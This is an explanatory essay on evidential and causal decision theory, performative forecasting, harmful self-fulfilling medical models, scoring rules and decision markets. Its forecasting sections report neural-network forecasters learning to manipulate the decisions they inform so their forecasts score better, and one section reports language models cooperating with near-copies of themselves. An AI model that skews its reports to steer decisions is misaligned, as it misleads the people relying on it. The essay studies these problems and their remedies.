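The argument depends on people knowing what drives their choices. Lewis objected that some people don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should be correct for them too. Paul Horwich added that a person may know their desires but not how those desires lead to a choice. If I am unsure whether I decide by maximizing expected utility, I can still learn something about myself from my decision, and so about what a good predictor foresaw.

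Eells responded with a version in which the chooser revises their beliefs step by step while deliberating. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) argues that some such processes break the correlation between act and prediction. But Huttegger calls his proposal modest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that evidential and causal decision theory can still disagree if the predictor knows more about the chooser's decision-making than the chooser does.

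Neal constructs a case in which people can't tell from a craving whether they have the lesion, because everyone wants to smoke. Everyone also knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. The lesion affects only how people reason, making them more likely to follow a rule such as causal decision theory. People with the lesion therefore smoke more often, although interviews find no difference in their beliefs or desires. A person gets evidence that they have the lesion only when they decide to smoke, so evidential decision theory seems to imply that they should abstain.

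Ahmed dismissed such cases as absurd because the lesion would also have to increase smoking among people who don't know about the correlation, whose choices don't depend on which decision theory they use. Neal answers that we can suppose everyone knows. Eells argued that a rational person's decision rule can't depend on a lesion. But philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for over fifty years, so many careful people must be using the wrong rule. The tickle defence therefore works for many everyday decisions, in which people can tell what they want and why, but it doesn't make the two theories equivalent.

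### Ahmed's case for the evidential view

Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, argues that people make better decisions if they consider what their choices reveal instead of what those choices cause. One argument for this, which philosophers call "Why ain'cha rich?", is that people who decide this way end up with more money. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $11,000.

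Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. Those who took one box found a million dollars in it and would have left with $1,000 more if they had taken both. Neal supports this reply with a variant in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone in a population. Every closed box contains the million if most of the population would take one box, and is empty otherwise. The participants know that either 80% or 20% of their population would take one box, and they consider both equally likely.

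| Population | Those who take one box get | Those who take both get |
|---|---|---|
| 80% take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 20% take one box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average, if the populations are equally large | $800,000 | $201,000 |

A participant who thinks they are typical treats their own choice as a sign of what the majority does, so the evidential scores are $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for both. But in each population, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one. The averages favour one box only because most people who take one box live in the population where the boxes are full, the same kind of imbalance that made the hospital's drug look harmful.

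Anyone who found out which population they were in would take both boxes, but this may not settle what to do before finding out. Ahmed answers arguments of this kind by saying that finding out creates a different problem. A participant's act is a sign of what the box contains only until they find out, so it can be rational to choose differently afterwards. Insisting that only the causal facts matter in both cases would assume what causal theorists are trying to prove. Ahmed's answer is consistent, but it would equally justify withholding the drug from patients whose severity the hospital hadn't recorded. An evidential theorist can avoid that conclusion by pointing out that the hospital knows why it is withholding the drug, which is the tickle defence again.

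The income comparison also has a statistical weakness, since it compares people who already follow different rules. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes to measure a decision theory by what would happen if someone made a whole population follow it, for example through education. By this measure, under certain assumptions, the best rule is to choose the option that would turn out best according to one's own causal model. In Newcomb's problem, teaching people to take one box fills their boxes if it happens before the predictor examines them, but costs them $1,000 each if it happens afterwards. Causal theorists can accept both points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they may say that it is rational to develop a disposition to take one box ahead of time, even though the act itself is irrational.

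Ahmed argues that causal choosers, too, could have done better. In his Newcomb insurance problem, the closed box contains $100 or nothing and the open box is empty. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, the chooser must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If the predictor is more than 75% accurate, both theories favour betting that it was right. Someone who takes one box and makes this bet gets $125 or −$75, depending on the prediction. Taking both boxes and making the opposite bet would have paid $175 or −$25, which is $50 more in either case.

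One reply is that a theory of choice should assess decisions one at a time, as a person makes them, since nobody can carry out a whole sequence at once. Neal argues instead that the problem could hardly arise. A causal chooser who tries to pick the best overall plan will keep changing their mind, because each tentative decision makes the alternative look better. Only a detailed simulation of their thoughts could predict their final choice.

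Ahmed's other main objection concerns determinism. Suppose you are certain that the distant past has settled everything you will do. Bet 1 wins $10 if the past made it inevitable that you would take bet 2, and loses $1 otherwise. Bet 2 wins $1 in that case and loses $10 otherwise. Your choice can't affect the past, and bet 1 is $9 better in both cases, so a causal chooser takes it. But anyone who takes bet 1 is certain to lose $1, and would have been certain to win $1 by taking bet 2. No predictor set this up to reward irrational people. Some causal theorists have amended the theory in response, and others, including James Joyce, defend it as it stands.

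### When the prediction works by statistics and when by simulation

Much of this debate leaves open how the predictor works, but in Neal's analysis the answer depends on it. He first describes a predictor that anyone with enough money and few scruples could build from statistics on how different kinds of people choose. Suppose 5% of people in one group and 55% in another would take one box, and the first group makes up 80% of the population. If the predictor predicts one box for everyone in the second group and for a random 14% of the first, it will correctly predict the choices of about 77% of the people who take one box and 77% of those who take both. That is well above the 50.05% accuracy at which the theories start to conflict.

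A participant's choice is evidence about the closed box only if she doesn't already know too much about how the prediction was made. If a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked only about her subject, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can tell before she decides that the closed box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, and under both theories she should take both boxes. Neal shows that participants who don't know how the categories differ can reasonably apply the predictor's general accuracy to themselves.

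He argues that they should take both boxes. Some mixture of upbringing, reading and genes connects their choice to the prediction, and a person who learned exactly how that connection worked would take both. Since this is true of every possible connection, a person who doesn't know which one is real should take both too. Ahmed would reject this last step, as he does with the two populations. But the example shows that the conflict between the theories can arise without a supernatural predictor.

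To reach an accuracy such as 99.99%, Neal thinks that a predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation is conscious, participants can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one. A simulated participant who takes one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real person's box. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the simulated participant cares about the real one, then

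U(one box) − U(both) = ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500,

so a causal chooser should take one box as well. The high accuracy doesn't itself change the answer. It changes because the chooser may now be causing the prediction. This conclusion requires that a simulation of a person would be conscious, and that it would care what happens to the original. Neal accepts both assumptions, but not everyone does.

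### Forecasting one's own choice

Since P(s | a) is normally defined as P(s and a) / P(a), an evidential score seems to require a probability for the act itself. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that people shouldn't assign probabilities to acts while choosing between them, which Levi described as deliberation crowding out prediction.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, bases his argument on betting. Suppose someone choosing between tea and coffee prefers tea, and can buy a bet that pays $10 if they choose tea. Even at $9.99, they can buy the bet, choose tea and gain a cent, so they should be willing to pay any price up to $10. If the price they are willing to pay measures how probable they think it is that they will choose tea, they must be certain that they will.

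On Levi's view, people can deliberate only about acts that they regard as serious possibilities. If someone choosing between tea and coffee is certain they will choose tea, coffee is no longer an option. A rational person would be certain they will avoid every bad option, so the rules of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi concludes that choosers should not assign probabilities to their own choices. He claims that such probabilities would be useless, not that having them is incoherent. Spohn likewise argued that they play no part in working out which option is best.

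Levi took this as a reason to reject Newcomb's problem. People often describe the predictor's reliability as the probability that someone will take one box if the predictor expected it. Converting this into the probability that the predictor expected one box if someone takes it requires knowing how often the predictor makes each prediction, and these numbers together imply a probability for the act. Neal avoids the conversion by defining accuracy as the probability of the prediction given the act. Levi accepts theories that use the probabilities of outcomes given each act and assign none to the act itself, so his argument doesn't rule out calculating the expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000.

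The betting argument has other critics. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objected that a person's willingness to take a bet together with an act doesn't show what they would pay for the bet on its own. Levi answered that while a person controls the act, they can't consider the bet on its own. Joyce objected that bets are a bad way to measure a person's probabilities for their own acts. A bet on tea gives a person a new reason to choose tea, much as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures. A person can have a probability for their own act even if bets can't measure it.

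Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis altogether and suggests many theoretical uses for such probabilities. He warns that if the thesis were true, ordinary deliberation would leave gaps in people's beliefs and threaten basic parts of probability theory, including the usual definition of conditional probability.

A well-known problem for causal decision theory suggests one such use. A man has to spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's movements well, is waiting for him in one of the two cities. Suppose Death's predictions are 99% accurate. If the man is 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, the probability that Death is there is

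0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 89%,

so Damascus looks safer. As he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo starts to look safer, and his beliefs settle only when he considers both choices equally likely. His forecast of his own act therefore affects the causal scores. In Newcomb's problem the same kind of forecast changes p, but it changes both scores equally and so makes no difference. Levi could reply that this is one more reason to reject causal decision theory, which he did.

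Levi's argument establishes that the odds people accept on their own choices, while they are still choosing, are not forecasts. Joyce adds that people who consider themselves free needn't match their beliefs about their own acts to past evidence. If someone has skipped the gym on nine of the last ten Mondays, a friend has good reason to expect them to skip it today. But that person can accept the record and still decide to go. Once they have decided, their decision is better evidence of what they will do than the record is.

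### Causes from the standpoint of an agent

The philosopher Frank Ramsey connected causation with the standpoint of a person making a decision. In 1929 he observed that an act can be evidence about the past for other people, or for the same person later, but not for the person deciding whether to do it. For that person, only the future depends on the act. Huw Price developed this into causal perspectivalism, the view that the distinction between cause and effect reflects the standpoint of agents. On this view, to believe that A causes B is, roughly, to believe that B would be more likely if one freely chose to bring about A.

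On this view, an interventional probability is a conditional probability as assessed by someone who treats the act as open. A nurse who sees a prescription for a strong drug can infer that the patient is very ill, but the doctor writing it can't learn anything about the patient from their own decision. Price uses this idea to reconcile the two decision theories. An act counts as a means to an outcome if the outcome remains more likely given the act when one considers the act as a free choice. The difficult part of Newcomb's problem is then to say whether the prediction remains correlated with the choice from the chooser's own standpoint.

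The main objection is that causes would exist without agents. Friction between continental plates caused earthquakes long before anyone could choose anything, and nobody can move a continent now. Price and Peter Menzies replied by comparing causation to colour. Grass would be green even if nobody were there to see it, although people's concept of green depends on how things look to them. Likewise, we can call friction the cause of an earthquake because the plates resemble smaller systems that people can manipulate. Critics respond that the plates have to resemble those systems in their causal properties, so the account relies on the concept it was meant to explain.

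The objection seems right about the facts, even if Ramsey and Price are right about where the concept comes from. Being an agent gives people a reason to ask what share of patients would die if the hospital treated everyone. A visitor who will never treat a patient can still ask this, and the answer is 22.5% for the visitor as well as for the doctor.

### What language models choose

Newcomb-like problems are less far-fetched for software than for people. Neal points out that a predictor could predict an AI system's choice perfectly by running a copy of it in the same artificial environment. He leaves open whether the right decision for such a system is the same as for a human. Two agents that run on the same language model also resemble each other because they share the same training, so one agent's choice is evidence about the other's.

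Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told the models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level.

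When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a similarity score, six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at a score of 80%, but never at the highest scores. GPT-4o mixed both choices throughout.

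The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was self-interested. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated an expected payoff from it. Suppose both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the players make the same choice with probability m, the evidential scores are

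V(cooperate) = 3m

V(defect) = 1 × m + 5 × (1 − m) = 5 − 4m

Cooperating is then better when m is above about 71%. More often, the models assumed that a player who didn't copy their choice would defect, which, with these payoffs, makes cooperating better whenever the score is above 33%. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as causal decision theory recommends.

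The models probably weren't following a settled theory. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and that some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. Three models also cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable. More capable models do seem to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory, though. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported this pattern in 2025, and Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic also found it.

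A model that cooperates with a near copy of itself won't necessarily abstain from smoking in the smoking lesion case or withhold the hospital's drug. In the game, its choice is evidence about the copy's choice because the two reason alike, but the hospital's records reflect the habits of doctors who chose for other reasons.

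## Forecasts that influence the decisions they inform

The predictor in Newcomb's problem keeps its prediction secret, so the prediction can't affect what anyone chooses, but most useful forecasts are public. Drivers who hear a forecast of heavy traffic take another road, and customers who hear that their bank may fail withdraw their money. Such forecasts are called performative because they influence the outcomes they describe. The forecaster therefore needs to know how likely an outcome is once people have heard the forecast.

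Write F for the forecast probability of an outcome Y. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define a correct performative forecast as one that satisfies

F = P(Y | do(F)).

The right-hand side is the probability of the outcome if someone publishes F. A correct forecast is therefore a fixed point, a value of F for which the outcome has probability F once the forecast is public.

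### Forecasting problems with no correct answer, or several

Suppose a large outbreak is certain unless the government orders social distancing, which always prevents it. The government orders distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. If the forecaster announces 90%, the government acts and there is no outbreak, but if the forecaster announces 10%, the government does nothing and the outbreak happens. Any forecast from 0% to 100% will be wrong, even if the forecaster knows everything about the virus and the government.

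The difficulty comes from the government's abrupt response. Suppose instead that people take more care the higher the forecast is, so that

P(outbreak | do(F)) = 0.9 − 0.8F.

A forecast of 50% is then correct. At least one correct forecast exists whenever the probability changes continuously with the forecast. But a correct forecast may not serve the public best. An honest forecast of 50% leaves a 50% risk of an outbreak, whereas a false forecast of 100% would cut the risk to 10%.

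Other problems have more than one correct answer. Suppose a bank's customers rush to withdraw their money whenever the published forecast of its failure is above 50%. The bank has a 98% chance of failing if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Forecasts of 10% and 98% would each be correct if published, and a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated with either.

Common measures of accuracy give a better score to the forecast that leads to panic. One such measure is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. For a correct forecast p, this error averages p(1 − p), which is 0.09 if customers stay calm and about 0.02 if they panic, because a bank run is easier to predict. A forecaster who minimises the error will therefore choose the forecast that leads to panic. Choosing the better outcome requires considering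 which one people would prefer.

### Retraining a model on the reactions to it

Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*. They wrote D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once people react to a model with parameters θ, such as the weights in a neural network. For example, a bank may charge more interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Borrowers may also change their payment habits to get a better score.

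*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since then, which has two main targets. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its deployment would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model, deployed in its place, would have a lower average error.

The stable forecast and the optimal forecast can be far apart. Suppose customers of another bank react more strongly to higher forecasts, so that P(failure | do(F)) = 0.3 + 0.6F. A forecaster who starts at 30% and keeps updating to match the failure rate will announce 48%, then 59%, then 65%, and eventually settle at 75%. This is the only correct forecast, and its expected squared error is 0.19. A forecast of 100% is false, because it makes failure 90% likely, and it harms the bank more than any other forecast would. It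 is still the optimal forecast because its expected squared error is 0.10, the lowest possible.

According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, repeated retraining will reach a stable model if the error measure and people's reactions are smooth enough. Finding the optimal model is usually much harder, because it depends on how people would react to models that nobody has deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues classify problems by how much developers know about those reactions.

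Both targets reward accuracy when the error measure does, but accuracy may not be what the users want. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, many of these students graduate, which is what the schools want, and the predictions about them turn out to be wrong.

### A harmful model that still looks accurate

A model can also stay accurate while its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), describes a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients to relieve their illness. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use the centre's records to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with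 fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though they are the ones it would have helped, because radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours.

With invented figures for 1,000 patients, the result could look like this.

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survival when all got radiotherapy | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
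| Fast-growing | 500 | 50% | 50% | 30% |

The predictions match the records perfectly. If the centre treats only patients with a predicted survival above 60%, 100 more people will die within six months.

Hospitals often check a model by its discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients by risk. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. With two groups, it is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths among patients with fast-growing ones. When everyone got radiotherapy, it was

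(350/600 + 250/400) / 2 ≈ 0.60.

Under the new policy it is

(350/500 + 350/500) / 2 = 0.70.

The model seems to have improved, because taking an effective treatment away from the patients with worse prospects has widened the gap between the groups.

If the same figures are reversed, a beneficial model seems to get worse. Suppose the centre had at first treated nobody, then used predictions to treat the patients with the worst prospects. Survival with fast-growing tumours would rise from 30% to 50%, and the AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. If the centre withdrew the model because of the lower AUC, it would end a policy that saved 100 lives.

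Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved their results for a simple setting with two groups of patients and one treatment, which doctors had previously given to everyone or to no one. If the new policy treats only the group with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC can't fall. To tell whether a model did harm in this setting, one needs to know only the old policy, whether the AUC rose or fell, and whether the model predicts something desirable, such as survival, or undesirable, such as a heart attack. These are enough because treatment changes for only one group. The model's accuracy on past records makes no difference. In simulations, some models did harm even when treatment effects were moderate, and some of the harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

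Calibration is a better warning sign. The cancer centre's model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated on past records and stays calibrated once it guides treatment, then for each group either the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on the outcome. The forecast equals the survival rate under the old policy, so if it also equals the rate under the new one, survival hasn't changed. A model that improves survival for a group must therefore become miscalibrated for that group.

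The proof relies on each group having its own forecast. If several kinds of patients shared one predicted risk, better survival for some could cancel out worse survival for others, and the model could stay calibrated while changing many people's treatment. A model can lose calibration because patients do better than predicted or because they do worse, so losing it isn't a good sign in itself.

Retraining would hide the harm at the cancer centre. The new model would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre would continue not to treat them, and 30% of them would survive. This forecast is a fixed point, meaning that acting on it produces the outcome it predicts, so it would pass every later check of its calibration. If the centre had set its threshold at 40% instead of 60%, a forecast of 50% would have been correct for these patients because they would have kept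 their treatment, but a forecast of 30% would also have been correct because they would have lost it.

The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions this way. For instance, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with poor prospects from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize American and European regulators for planning to monitor mainly how well models predict and, like the Pittsburgh pneumonia researchers, recommend randomizing which caregivers can use a model. It is unknown how many models now in use have harmed patients in this way.

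### Forecasting the outcome of each action

The centre would have avoided its mistake if it had asked for forecasts of survival both with and without radiotherapy. For fast-growing tumours, the forecasts are 50% with radiotherapy and 30% without it. For slow-growing tumours, they are 70% either way. These forecasts remain correct whichever patients the centre treats.

Boeken and colleagues apply the same remedy to the epidemic. The forecaster now announces that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. The government orders distancing, and no outbreak follows. The forecast is correct for both the policy the government chose and the one it rejected. The contradiction disappears because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the government's decision, and the forecaster has predicted the outcome of each option.

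They call the target of a conditional forecast forecast-invariant if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

so that, once we know the action A, the forecast makes no further difference. This holds if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action and no confounder influences both. If citizens also stay at home because they have read the forecast, the forecaster has to condition on that too. Boeken and colleagues proved that if we know only which variables influence which others, this kind of separation is exactly what guarantees that a correct forecast exists. It also ends the cycle of retraining, because people's reactions no longer change the probabilities that the model is trying to learn.

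Conditioning on the action isn't enough if there is a confounder, such as severity in the first section's hospital example. Publishing a forecast of P(death | drug) could change which patients doctors treat, and so change P(death | drug) itself. The forecaster would also have to condition on severity, or forecast P(death | do(drug)) instead. Similarly, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could forecast default at each interest rate, but borrowers could still change their habits to get a better score.

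### Paying forecasters to be honest

Conditional forecasts also create a problem, because nobody finds out whether the forecast for a rejected action was true. Suppose a firm pays a forecaster according to a scoring rule, a formula that depends on the forecast and the outcome. A rule is proper if honest forecasts earn the most on average. A rule that lowers the payment as the squared error grows is proper when forecasts don't influence anything.

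Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how scoring rules meant to reward honest forecasts fail when the forecasts influence decisions. In a version of their example, a firm wants to choose whichever of two projects is more likely to succeed. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the firm chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the firm chooses B, and the expected squared error falls to 0.19. The forecast for B is accurate, and the firm never learns that the forecaster lied about A because it doesn't pursue that project.

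Othman and Sandholm proved that a decision-maker who relies on a single forecaster can't fix this with any symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. An intensive care unit provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast is correct for them. A forecast of exactly 70% has the smallest expected error, but it doesn't trigger the extra care, so 90% of them die. If the unit instead asks for the risk with and without extra care, the forecaster scores best by claiming that the care would raise the risk above 90%. The unit then withholds the care, and the expected squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for an honest forecast.

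Boeken and colleagues proved more broadly that, under mild conditions, no ordinary scoring rule rewards honesty for every way in which people might respond to a forecast. Honest forecasts might lead people to choose an action whose outcome is hard to predict, while a false forecast would lead them to choose one whose outcome is easy to predict. The forecaster may then gain more from the easier task than they lose by being wrong, even about the action people take.

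They propose two solutions. One is to pay the forecaster in proportion to how well things turn out, with a small bonus for accuracy. If success is worth 1 to the firm, choosing project B instead of A costs it 0.25 on average. A bonus of 0.2 × (1 − squared error) is too small to make that worthwhile for the forecaster:

honest forecast: 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65

false forecast: 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 ≈ 0.41

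This works if the firm can say how much each outcome is worth to it, which is often difficult. It also gives the forecaster the same goal as the firm, so the forecaster effectively chooses the project.

The other solution uses the fact that the expected squared error of a forecast f, when the true probability is p, has two parts:

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the forecaster's mistake, and the second is the unpredictability of the outcome. A forecaster who pays only for the first part gains nothing by steering people towards predictable actions. Nobody knows p, but the firm can estimate the first part from n similar cases in which it took the same action. If the outcome occurred in a share q of them, then

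(f − q)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1)

is correct on average.

Under this rule, a forecaster no longer gains by lying about project A, but loses nothing by it either, because the firm still never tries project A. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts for every action by giving each one some chance of being chosen and dividing the forecaster's score by the probability of the action chosen. The score for an action chosen 1% of the time is then multiplied by 100. An intensive care unit using this method would sometimes have to withhold care that its doctors believed would save a patient's life.

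### Making forecasters compete

Hudson avoids most of this problem by using at least two forecasters and paying each one their own score minus the average score of the others. If the firm switches to a more predictable project, every forecaster's score rises equally, so no one is paid more.

Suppose the firm uses the more optimistic of two forecasts for each project. If one forecaster claims that project A has a 20% chance of success and the other honestly says 50%, the firm chooses A. The liar's expected squared error is larger by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, so the liar loses 0.09 and the honest forecaster gains it. If both claim 20%, the firm chooses B and both score zero, but either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A. A forecaster who persuades the firm to choose B by exaggerating its chance of success to 60% will also score worse than one who said 25%.

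Hudson proved that under this kind of competitive scoring rule, the firm always chooses its preferred action once no forecaster can gain by changing their report. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

He also tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions. The training rewarded them for any influence on the decision that made their forecasts more accurate. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation from networks that had already learned it.

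The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In one version of the experiment, the competing forecasts differed slightly and the method still worked. But people usually consult several forecasters because each knows something different, and Hudson leaves the theory of that case to future work.

### Markets that advise on decisions

Markets are an older way of making forecasters compete, and they are useful mainly when traders know different things. In *My Best Idea* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson says he had the idea in April 1996 of using markets to choose between actions. He calls these decision markets, and their use in government futarchy.

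Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to fire the chief executive. It opens one market on what the company's shares will be worth in six months if it fires the chief executive, and another on what they will be worth if it doesn't. The board compares the two prices and chooses the option with the higher price. The market whose condition wasn't met then refunds all its bets.

A trader in the first market gains or loses money only if the board fires the chief executive, so traders will bid what they expect the shares to be worth given a firing. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025) that boards instead need to know how the firing itself would affect the share value. Suppose traders expect a new chief executive to do slightly better, but also suspect that the chair has a grudge against the current one and might damage the company to hurt them. A firing would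 be evidence of the grudge, so the price in the first market could be low even if the firing itself would help. A board that follows such prices is in effect using evidential decision theory. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, made the same point with an imaginary election in which the winner has no effect on the risk of nuclear attack, but the probability of an attack still differs depending on which candidate's victory it is conditioned on.

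Dynomight argues, using an example with two coins, that this can happen even when the decision depends only on market prices and nobody's hidden motives matter. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin that lands the same way on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a market whose contracts pay $1 for heads. When the markets close, someone flips the coin with the higher price, and traders in the other market get their money back.

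Coin A is the better choice for anyone who knows only this. But if traders expect to learn which version coin B is before the markets close, a contract on it is worth more than 60 cents. If it is the heads version, the price will rise and the contract will pay $1; if it is the tails version, the price will fall and traders will get a refund. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction market site Manifold, turned this into a real market. Under its rules, traders would learn which version coin B was 24 hours before the close. Until then, they bid its price far above coin A's.

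In that market, the prices were right by the time they determined the choice. Dynomight then described a version in which the error can last until the end. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close and an equal chance that traders learn the truth about coin B. In 200 such markets, about 100 would close before traders learned it. If coin B had the higher price in all of those 100, it would land heads 59 times. In the other 100, traders would learn the truth first, and coin B would be flipped only in the 59 markets where it always lands heads. It would land heads in 118 of 159 flips overall, so a contract on it is worth about 74 cents. Traders would still choose coin B over a coin A that landed heads 73% of the time, even though coin B lands heads only 59% of the time when the markets close early.

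### Whether better timing solves the problem

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both coin examples, but he argues that this happens only when new information appears after traders set the prices and before someone makes the decision. He calls this decision selection bias.

The bias can also arise when the decision-maker knows more than the traders. Suppose traders think two situations are equally likely. If the chief executive stays, the company's shares will be worth $140 in the first situation and $50 in the second. If the chief executive leaves, they will be worth $100 in both. The board knows which situation it is in and fires the chief executive only in the second. The market will therefore price the shares at $140 if the chief executive stays and $100 if the chief executive is fired. But if the board kept the chief executive in both situations,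 the shares would be worth only $95 on average. Hanson discusses a similar case in *Decision Selection Bias* and argues from other examples that the bias rarely reverses the advice.

His remedy is to let people with inside information trade, and to announce the decision just before making it, so that traders don't have to worry about what the decision-maker might learn later. If nobody knows when the decision will come, a new market can open before each possible decision time, with waiting as a third option. In the second coin example, traders would then price an immediate flip of coin B, which is worth 59 cents.

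Dynomight also claims to have proved that no system of payouts can make traders always bid their true beliefs if the market cancels bets when the price is low. Two traders might agree about what will happen if the price ends up high enough, but disagree about what would happen otherwise. Since both get a refund if the price is too low, they will bid the same amount despite having different beliefs. Dynomight corrected an error that a reader found in the first version of the proof.

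The proof is about bids in a single market, but a decision-maker only needs to identify the best option. The commenter So8res objected that traders have no reason to push a bad option into first place. Anyone whose bid raises the price of coin B above coin A's can't treat the higher price as evidence that someone else knows more. The objection is right for the last bid before a decision, but not if new information may still appear. In the second coin example, someone who buys coin B at 61 cents loses 2 cents on average if the market closes before the truth comes out. If the truth comes out first, they have a 59% chance of gaining 39 cents and otherwise get their money back. The objection therefore supports Hanson's conclusion that timing matters, but it doesn't show that decision markets work regardless of timing.

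### Random decisions and their cost

Random decisions would remove the bias without any assumptions about timing. Hanson has suggested rolling two dice and, if both show a one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Bets that count only in those cases would give interventional probabilities, because a coin flip isn't evidence of anything else. But the decision-maker would sometimes have to accept a bad policy or reject a good one.

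To reduce this drawback, Hanson proposes randomly rejecting 5% of the policies that the market would otherwise have approved, but never randomly adopting any. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a policy, although the estimates for adopted policies could still be biased. A reader asked whether the bets would have to count only when the rejection was random. It seems they would. If the market rejects 500 of 1,000 proposals and 25 of the other 500 are rejected at random, fewer than 5% of the rejections are random, so the price will still mostly reflect the ordinary ones.

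A later argument holds that futarchy is parasitic on whatever it governs, because traders profit from betting on the general state of the economy while the public pays for bad policies. Suppose a government considers building an enormous bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. Its market pays according to national welfare, which will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, and the two are equally likely. The bull would lower welfare by 2. But traders expect the market to approve it 80% of the time if good times are coming and 20% of the time otherwise. The conditional estimates are then

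with approval: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 88

with rejection: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60

The market therefore favours the bull. It could likewise reject a helpful economic rescue package because approval would suggest that a crisis was coming. Deciding 5% of cases by coin flip would reduce the bull's apparent advantage only from 28 to 26.5, unless bets counted in those cases alone.

On this view, the market needs no outside confounder. If traders believe that governments build bronze bulls in good times, those who expect good times will bid for approval, and their bids will make the belief true. However, this works only if approval reveals something the prices haven't. If the closing prices alone decide, and the last traders to bid can see everything those prices reflect, they learn nothing new from approval and should price the two options 2 points apart, with rejection ahead. The argument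 is more convincing when traders still have private information at the close, which is also when a market would be most useful.

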